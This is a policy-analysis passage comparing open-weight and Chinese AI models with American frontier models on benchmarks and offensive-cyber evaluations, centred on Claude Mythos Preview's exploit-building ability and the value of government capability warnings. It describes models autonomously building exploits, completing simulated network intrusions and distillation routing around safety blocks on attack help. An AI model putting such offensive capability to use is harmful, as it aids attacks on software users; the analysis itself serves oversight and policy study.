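The 2026 figure of four months depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch recalculated the index many times, each time with a random selection of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. This standard is weaker than requiring the open-weight model to be as good, because it only requires that the closed model not be clearly better. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher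 central score, the gap rose to six months.

Epoch says even this may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

### CAISI on DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The two estimates differ by six months because CAISI and DeepSeek chose different tests.

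CAISI committed to a set of nine benchmarks before it saw the results. Two were held out, so developers could not have trained on the questions: PortBench, which CAISI wrote, and a part of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that only a few outsiders have seen. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on six of the nine.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
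| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, held out) | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, held out) | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |

On CAISI's combined scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

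DeepSeek V4 is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 34 behind on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same scores as DeepSeek V4 on both. The gap may be wider on PortBench because it is harder in ways that favour the largest models, while all the good models score close together near the top of the public test. Part of the explanation may also be that DeepSeek tuned its model to the public test, but these two tests do not prove it.

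CAISI weighted five subjects equally, which also lengthens the gap. DeepSeek V4 did badly on the single current benchmarks for hacking and abstract reasoning, and each of these counted as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together, on which it did well. Someone interested mainly in dangerous skills might want even more weight on hacking, and someone choosing a model for homework would want much less.

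In July CAISI examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and its cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was about four months old. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it between three weeks and two months behind. On PortBench, though, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, slightly below DeepSeek V4 and far below Opus 4.6.

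The fall from eight months to six is not clear evidence that China was catching up, because CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 left out abstract reasoning, one of the subjects in which DeepSeek V4 had lagged most.

### Cyber skills

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' cyber skills since 2023 and published its first estimate of the gap between open-weight and frontier models in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

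AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 did about as well as Opus 4.5, a model from five months earlier.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The model has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was therefore more than seven months, outside AISI's headline range. AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and a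 model may get stuck either because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

The two governments' results support each other. CAISI and AISI used different tasks, but both found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on cyber skills, except on AISI's long attack tasks.

### Percentages and weeks at the top

Other well-known comparisons measure the gap in score rather than time. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Stanford University's annual AI Index found that the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March 2026. The scores are ratings based on which of two answers people prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503, so its lead was about 40 points.

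On the usual scale for such ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 40-point lead means that people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Expressing that lead as 2.7 percent means little, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the lead to 1.6 percent without changing people's preferences. The gap had grown since February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was 0.4 percent behind o1, although China was widely described as drawing level.

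Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, found a gap of 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 percent. Converting these percentages into months would require knowing how fast the leader's score had been rising.

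A model now stays top of the ECI for a median of seven weeks, but this measures competition among the leaders, all of them American in Epoch's comparison, and not the time a Chinese developer needs to catch up. The stays are short partly because new models come out often. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI and Anthropic together have released one every 51 days on average since late 2025. The Decoder points out in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* that each change of leader also brings a smaller gain than the jumps to GPT-4 or the first reasoning models. A rival can take first place with a slightly better model, so a short stay at the top doesn't mean that competitors quickly match large advances.

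### Estimates from the autumn of 2026

In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the shrinking gap on one popular index in a straight line, which projected that open-weight models would catch up with the leaders on 3 December 2026. He did not believe the projection because the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

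Other recent estimates are longer. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open models, put the gap at about 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on the length of tasks that models can complete. It also found a difference of five points on the ECI on 1 September, compared with Epoch's average of eight for January to May. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on a cyber version of the ECI. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips, the immaturity of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation.

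Leading models kept improving too. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon reached 166 on the ECI in October, tying with Claude Fable 5.1 below two other American models. So even if the gap measured in months is shrinking, followers may not be close to the newest models.

| Estimate | Period or date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, ECI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
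| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | 3 to 3.5 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models, five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, four subjects | About 6 months, 4 on cyber |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
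| Barry | October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days |

### One model, six answers

Differences in dates and models explain part of the disagreement, but several groups tested Kimi K3 within about a week of its release and still disagreed.

| Test | Result for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's own selection of 35 benchmarks | Beat Claude Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks old, on 30 of them |
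| People's votes on web page design | Ahead of the leading American models |
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| Preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old |
| ExploitBench (attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine) | Took full control in 0 of 41 tasks, against about 20 for the best American models |

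The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after the launch, reflected the results at the top of the table. The tests Moonshot selected leaned heavily towards images and agents, and none covered cyber skills, biology or chemistry. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of the weight in its index to agents and short programming tasks, where Kimi K3 was strong. scaling01 prefers the ECI because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty and relies less on hand-chosen weights.

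The cyber results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28 or 29. An average can also obscure occasional successes. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

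Distillation may explain why a model could be much better at programming than at hacking. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced help with cyberattacks, so a follower that trained on Claude's answers would collect plenty of ordinary code but few working exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as one possibility. Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking skills. If distillation is the reason, a general index will tend to understate how far followers are behind on the dangerous skills that leaders block most carefully.

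The organisations that publish these figures often have an interest in the result. Developers choose tests on which their models score well. CAISI is part of the standards agency NIST, which describes it as a key element in efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Mozilla wants open models to succeed.

CAISI's interest in the outcome is a reason to check its method, which holds up fairly well. CAISI settled on its tests in advance, reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science benchmark to rule out errors in its set-up, and got a result similar to the British institute's on GLM-5.2's cyber skills. But outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, because publishing a held-out test would spoil it, so they have to trust CAISI that the test is fair.

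### New capabilities

We can't tell from any of the averages how long rivals take to match a surprising new capability. GLM-5.2 had matched models released up to February 2026, but two closed models in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that AISI had ever seen. AISI warns that its own estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

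A gap measured by looking back counts only the capability levels that followers have already reached. It leaves out capabilities that nobody has matched yet, whose lags are still growing. Followers match the easy advances first, so an average lag calculated early will be too low if the hard ones take longer.

Most of the steps in these averages are also small. After the largest jump in Epoch's data, GPT-4, China took twice the average time to catch up. Cloutier and colleagues find a similar cycle among open-weight models, with the gap opening when a company introduces a new kind of model and closing as others work out how it was done. By their measure, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first closed reasoning model, from o1-preview to an updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. The original R1 had matched the full o1 in mathematics in half that time, so even for this one advance the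 measured lag depends on whether the test covers one subject or several.

For models that can carry out long tasks as agents, the same study found that followers took 4.8 months to catch up in one comparison and 6 in another. It concludes that the time to catch up halves with each new kind of model. But three periods are too few to predict the next case, especially since the analysts chose the models and benchmarks partly on subjective grounds. For example, they started the latest period with Claude Opus 4.5 because users found it reliable, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on the analysts' own tests.

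The estimates also measure the gap from the date the leader releases a model. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, so a gap measured from release leaves out the first seven months, when a rival would have learned the most from a warning. Followers sometimes hold models back too, as DeepMind did with Gopher.

In nearly every case behind these averages, followers could also use the leader's public models. A rival with only a warning might need longer than the four to eight months in most of these estimates.

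## Claude Mythos Preview and its followers, April to December 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated software exploits without human help, and that only selected defenders would get access. Rivals learned that a dangerous capability existed but could not query the model, so they were in roughly the same position as a state that receives a capability warning. The Chinese company Z.ai announced a model with similar exploit-building skill 129 days after Anthropic's announcement.

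### What Anthropic disclosed and withheld

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could misuse, and an exploit is working code that misuses it. Earlier models could find flaws but rarely produced a full exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about exploit development. Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those blocks into a complete attack.

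Anthropic (2026) named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's later study of Z.ai's model, reports that the programme had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software by September.

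Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but it published a 244-page system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent on CyberGym, a test built from known flaws in real software, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 66.6 percent. Anthropic also wrote of a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, most of them unrelated to hacking. A rival could infer that the hacking skill had come with a broad advance in the model, which is a small hint about the method. Anthropic kept the training recipe and the weights private.

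The April announcement contained much more than a capability warning would need. A warning to one government could leave out the scores, the comparison with the earlier model and the list of companies that thought the model worth using. If the announcement sped rivals up, a bare warning would probably have sped them up less.

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic also predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

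### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

Within weeks, the UK AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which made it harder for a rival to dismiss the announcement as marketing. The model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level tasks. It was also the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, finishing all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and 22 steps on average.

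In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation in three of ten (ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to show that the rise from three to six on the first attack was a real improvement. The second simulation is clearer evidence of progress, since no earlier model had completed it.

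By then, a government body had publicly reported, with numbers, much of what a capability warning would tell one state. The institute had also estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber skills were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. Rivals that followed these estimates would have known before April that such a model was coming, though not that it would come so soon.

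### The export restrictions of June

On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a single company needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including a foreign employee of Anthropic, could have access to the Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, three days earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that the company responded by switching off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

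Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the government never published the letter, but Reuters obtained a copy within three days. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). Anthropic described the problem as narrow, concerning the limits on Fable 5's help with certain cybersecurity tasks. The Commerce Department later allowed Anthropic to supply specific trusted partners, and Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* says the whole directive ended on 30 June, 18 days after it began.

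From the letter, a rival government could learn that American officials took the danger seriously, which it could not learn from Anthropic. The letter was good evidence of this because a government gives up a lot more by stopping the sale of a leading American product than by talking about a danger. Officials also named the use they feared, military intelligence. A capability warning would include both pieces of information, which in this case reached China through the press.

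But the signal came 66 days after the announcement and well after the British tests. It contained nothing about how to build such a model. An observer could also have read the withdrawal 18 days later as a sign that the danger was smaller than the letter implied. The letter also came too late to affect Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.2, which was out within four days.

### OpenAI's models

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the end of April, at most 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. The UK institute found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks, and took this as a sign that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). OpenAI could not have trained a frontier model from scratch in three weeks, so the announcement can have done little to produce GPT-5.5, though it may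 have changed how OpenAI tested or described it.

Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its launch caused no comparable alarm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the models scored equally partly because some tests had become too easy. Mythos Preview was close to the ceiling on CyberGym, so a somewhat weaker model could score almost as well. Its lead was larger on harder tests of exploit-building. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend of early 2025 (90 percent range, 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (range, 1 to 5 months). The ranges overlap, so the size of Anthropic's lead is uncertain, but GPT-5.5 probably did not fully match Mythos Preview.

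By late June OpenAI had a more specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). That puts the American lag at under 23 days by an easy standard and under 77 by a harder one. A government thinking of warning China needs a different figure.

### GLM-5.2 and finding bugs

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, about ten weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and put the weights online for anyone to use. Within days, SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos on targeted bug-finding, citing tests by the security company Semgrep and reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on agent tasks and cost about half as much to run.

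If this counts as matching, the Chinese lag was 70 days. But finding flaws had worried Anthropic less than the rest of the work, and Mythos was least necessary for it, because security researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it. Targeted tests also usually remove much of the difficulty, because the tester decides in advance what sort of flaw the model should look for. On broader tests by the American and British institutes, GLM-5.2 did at best as well as Opus 4.6, a model older than Mythos Preview.

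GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 real flaws into attacks. Z.ai's next model scored more than twice that.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It said the model was good enough at hacking that it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported the company's own results:

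| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |

The CyberGym result is weak evidence of which model is better, because leading models now score so close together. A high score also doesn't mean that a model can find new flaws. An analysis of the launch by the Italian company noze, *GLM-5.3* (2026), notes that the CyberGym paper reports 759 crashes of real software, only nine of which people could confirm as previously unknown vulnerabilities. On ExploitBench, whose task is closer to what alarmed Anthropic, GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5.

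Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Blanco (2026) gives the same figures in *GLM-5.3*.

GLM-5.3: 50 ÷ 410 = 12.2 percent

Mythos Preview: 56 ÷ 410 = 13.7 percent

The difference is 1.5 percentage points. With 410 attempts per model, the standard error of the difference (how much it would typically vary by chance) is about 2.3 points, so the result doesn't show that either model is better. This figure understates the uncertainty, because repeated attempts on the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, and the test contains only 41 flaws.

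A model can fail on most attempts and still break a large share of the targets. Mythos Preview succeeded in only 56 of 410 attempts, but Cheng and colleagues had found in May that it could run its own code on the target for 21 of the 41 flaws, about half.

Anthropic's comparison and Z.ai's are not entirely consistent. Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, so if GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos Preview, the 24-point gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 is larger than one would expect. This may be partly because Z.ai's figure gives credit for partial progress and combines the results of several rounds, while Anthropic counted complete exploits. The safest reading is that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at finishing exploits but had not caught up with Mythos 5.

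Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, because it argues that companies should be cautious about releasing such models openly, and a dangerous GLM-5.3 helps its case. But admitting that a cheaper rival equals its own restricted model is poor advertising. Other testers agreed on the general picture, if not on exact parity:

- On 17 September CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues report.
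- Irregular, an AI security firm, ran 13 attack scenarios with several stages. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, but still behind the leading closed ones (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

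### The lag by different standards

| Date in 2026 | Model | Days after 7 April | What it matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 | 23 at most | Completed a simulated network attack |
| 16 June | GLM-5.2 | 70 | Targeted bug-finding |
| By 23 June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 77 at most | Ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | 100 | Completed the network attack once in ten attempts, against three in ten for Mythos Preview in April |
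| 14 August | GLM-5.3, announced | 129 | Complete exploits on ExploitBench |
| About 28 August | GLM-5.3, weights released | About 143 | The same, for anyone who downloads the model |

The Chinese lag is therefore between ten weeks and nearly five months. The figure of 129 days seems the fairest, because it is based on the skill that Anthropic's announcement was about. It happens to be one day shorter than the gap between OpenAI's preview of o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Z.ai must have had the model for some time before announcing it, so 129 days is an upper limit for a government that wants to know when the rival state had the capability. For criminals, the relevant date is the release of the weights.

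All these figures leave out the period before 7 April, when a government warning would have revealed the most.

The UK institute put the usual cyber gap between open-weight and leading models at four to seven months in the summer of 2026. For a model announced on 7 April, that would mean a match between early August and early November, and GLM-5.3 arrived near the start of that range. Mythos Preview was not on public sale, unlike most of the earlier models in that comparison, but keeping it from rivals did not visibly lengthen the lag on this skill.

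One reason could be that rivals, including Chinese developers, could study a similar model, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released within the month. Companies that sell such models do try to block requests for advanced attacks. A warning about a model with no near equal on sale might help rivals less.

Matching Mythos Preview's general ability seems to have taken longer. In July, scaling01 used the Epoch Capabilities Index to forecast that China would match it in December at the earliest. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reported that in mid-October the top eight models on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard were still all closed, with open models a few months behind. GLM-5.3's strongest area was programming. It came second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, but KrASIA cautions that this does not mean it equals Fable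 5 in all areas.

So China had a model with the dangerous skill before it had one that matched Claude Mythos Preview's general ability. A government that used only the gap in general ability to estimate how long a warning's secret would last would have predicted Z.ai's model several months later than it appeared.

### Whether the announcement sped up Z.ai

Z.ai titled its launch post "GLM-5.3: Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". In AI research, an emergent skill is one that appears as a model improves, without the developer aiming for it. If the word is accurate, Z.ai was trying to improve the model's coding, its hacking ability improved as a side effect, and the news of Mythos Preview had little to do with it. This is plausible, since a model that can read a large program and form and test theories about how it behaves has many of the skills needed to attack it. Z.ai's co-founder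 Tang Jie said the model was "built to code", KrASIA reported.

Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai chose to spend compute on reinforcement learning for hacking, so the skill was not simply a side effect. The training may have needed good coding ability to work, however, so calling the skill "emergent" could be partly true.

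The important question is when Z.ai decided to pursue exploit capabilities. The company has not said, but its scores offer some evidence. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent on ExploitBench in June, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent two months later on an unchanged base model. The gain must have come from the later stages of training, which a company can redirect within weeks. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-5.5, Z.ai had time to learn of Claude Mythos Preview in April, change its plans and show results in August.

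The announcement also led to better targets for rivals. ExploitBench and a similar test, ExploitGym, appeared only after April, and Z.ai reported scores on both. Followers can use a public test to see what to practise and how far they still have to go. A team that had been training on ordinary software repairs might have added exploit-building once everyone was comparing models on it. A capability warning would not produce public benchmarks, so it would not help rivals in this way.

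There are also good reasons to think that Z.ai would have developed this capability without Anthropic's announcement. Cyber skills had been doubling every few months at the leading companies before April. Z.ai was selling its models as programmers, and security work was an obvious next market. GLM-5.2 was already good at finding bugs in June, which suggests that some of the work had begun before anyone could have responded fully to the news. Moonshot had read the same announcement and had a very capable general model, but its Kimi K3 scored zero on complete ExploitBench attacks in July. Knowing that the capability existed was not enough for Moonshot, which either did not try to match it or did not know how.

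The trend of early 2025 gives another rough check. If Mythos Preview was seven months early, as Epoch AI estimated, the leading developers would otherwise have reached its level in about November 2026. Z.ai, a follower, reached part of that level in August, which suggests that progress was faster than the trend implied. News of Mythos Preview may partly explain this, but the trend had already become steeper by February, before Anthropic announced anything. Epoch's range of 3 to 13 months puts the expected date between July 2026 and May 2027, so the news may also have had no effect.

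The announcement probably affected how much effort Z.ai put into its model's hacking ability between June and August, but it is unlikely to be what made that ability possible. Z.ai first needed a strong coding model, which it was already building. It seems more plausible that the announcement sped Z.ai up by some weeks than by many months, though that is a judgement from the order of events. Minutes of an April planning meeting would be better evidence of the effect than all the benchmark scores.

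### Lambert's criticism of the cyber-risk debate

The value of a warning also depends on whether the danger is real. Nathan Lambert, who had tried to work out o1's method in 2024, argued in early October that people had exaggerated the threat from Mythos. By then GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and anyone had been able to download it for more than a month, but there was little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos openly in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk.

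Lambert (2026) returned to the argument on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a month in which researchers had disclosed serious flaws in PHP, GitLab and other widely used software. He had been objecting to the podcast host Rob Wiblin's claim in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. He found the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's warning of "chaos" more reasonable. Lambert largely stood by his earlier view but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected an expensive period in which the software industry would have to change how it works.

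He also argued that a skilled model does not lead straight to a disaster. Epoch AI's staff had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. That is a serious attack, but a criminal would still have to set up the site, draw victims to it and make use of the stolen files.

His point about April is weaker than his point about September. By the time the weights of GLM-5.3 were available, defenders had spent nearly five months looking for flaws with Mythos Preview and had found thousands. A quiet September could mean that this head start worked, but it does not show what attackers would have done with the same model in April, when those flaws were still open. A month is also a short time to judge by, because victims often discover break-ins late and seldom know which model the attacker used.

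A foreign government would have had to judge the same claims before it could know which were right. If it believed the most alarming ones in April, it had reason both to repair its own software and to want such a model for its spies. If it shared Lambert's view, it had less reason to do either, and it might take the next American warning less seriously.

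## Estimating how much a warning would add

Public news of Claude Mythos Preview probably sped Z.ai up by some weeks, and a private warning would usually contain less information than that news. To estimate how much time a warning would save a rival, it helps to split the rival's work into parts and ask which of them a warning can shorten.

### Recognition, method and assembly

A rival that starts from nothing has to do three things before it matches a capability:

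1. Recognition. Its managers come to believe that the capability is within reach, and commit people and chips to it.
2. Method. Its researchers find a design, training data and a way of grading the model's attempts that work.
3. Assembly. It gets the chips, prepares the software and trains the model.

time to match = recognition + method + assembly

The sum is exact only if the rival finishes each step before starting the next. If it orders chips while its researchers are still experimenting, saving a month on one of those steps may save less than a month overall.

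Meta took about 17 months to start its copy of GPT-3, then only 45 days to prepare and 33 days to train the model. It could read the GPT-3 paper throughout those 17 months, so news that a capability exists makes recognition possible, but somebody still has to decide that the project is worth the money.

The table shows which parts past disclosures shortened for developers that had not already done the work.

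| Disclosure | Recognition | Method | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper | Yes | Partly, through published settings | No |
| AlphaFold 2 talk | Yes | Partly, through an outline of the design | No |
| GPT-4 release | A little, since rivals already expected larger models to be better | Hardly | A little, through outputs to train on |
| o1-preview release | Yes, it turned a rumour into a proven result | A few sentences | A little, through answers to train on |
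| DeepSeek-R1 release | Hardly, because o1 had already done this | Yes, in full | Yes, through the weights |
| Mythos Preview announcement | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Rumour about the Millennium problems | Yes | No | No |

A bare warning would resemble the cases in the last two rows. How soon the rival matches the capability depends on the work that remains. OpenAI, which already had a suitable model, needed about four days after the rumour. Epoch AI estimates that a rival that has to train a new model needs about three months for the training run alone.

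A warning can reveal methods if officials explain how they know what a model can do. Testers often need special techniques to draw out a dangerous skill, and *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a proposal for cooperation among government AI safety institutes, points out that sharing these techniques could help others misuse current or future models. In a bare warning, officials would say that the model can break into a hospital network without describing the prompts and tools that got it to do so.

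### What a rival's success does to beliefs

Economists have modelled recognition as a change in belief. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) describes a race between firms that do not know how hard the project is. When one firm succeeds at an intermediate stage, the other is discouraged because it is now less likely to win, but encouraged because the project may be easier than it feared. The news speeds the second firm up only if the encouragement outweighs the discouragement.

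Song and Zhao (2016), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, give a formula for the belief. Two firms work on a problem that is either solvable or impossible. At the start both put the chance that it is solvable at α. If it is solvable, each firm solves it at a constant rate H. As long as firms disclose any success at once, the belief after t months without news is

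belief = αe^(−2Ht) ÷ (αe^(−2Ht) + 1 − α)

The exponent contains a 2 because both firms have failed. Suppose each firm starts out 50 percent confident that the problem is solvable, and H is 0.1 a month, so that a solvable problem takes one firm ten months on average. After a year with no reported success, that confidence has fallen to 8 percent, and most managers would have moved the staff to other work. A believable report that someone has succeeded raises it to 100 percent.

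A rival learns less from the leader's silence if it expects the leader to keep a success secret. If it learns nothing from the silence, only its own failures count, so the 2 drops out of the exponent and the belief after a year is 23 percent. In Song and Zhao's model, firms hide late successes in the hope that the other firm will soon give up. A warning at that point would keep the other firm in the race, so a warning speeds up a rival most if it is about to abandon the project, and barely speeds it up if it was confident all along.

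The model overstates the effect of a warning in one way. In the model, a firm that discloses a success also hands over the solution, so both firms can start on the next stage. A government warning would change the rival's belief, but the rival would still have to find the solution itself.

### The limit when an announcement is coming

If the developer is going to announce the capability anyway, a warning can speed up a rival only by a limited amount. Suppose a government warns the rival today and the developer will announce the same facts w months from now.

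1. With the warning, the rival matches the capability after some number of months, D.
2. Without the warning, the rival learns the same facts in month w. It can then do exactly what it would have done after the warning, only w months later, so it matches the capability by month w + D at the latest.
3. The speed-up is the difference between the two dates, which is at most (w + D) − D = w.

A warning three months before an announcement can help a rival match the capability at most three months sooner. This limit holds however important the news is, and whether the rival responds calmly or in a panic.

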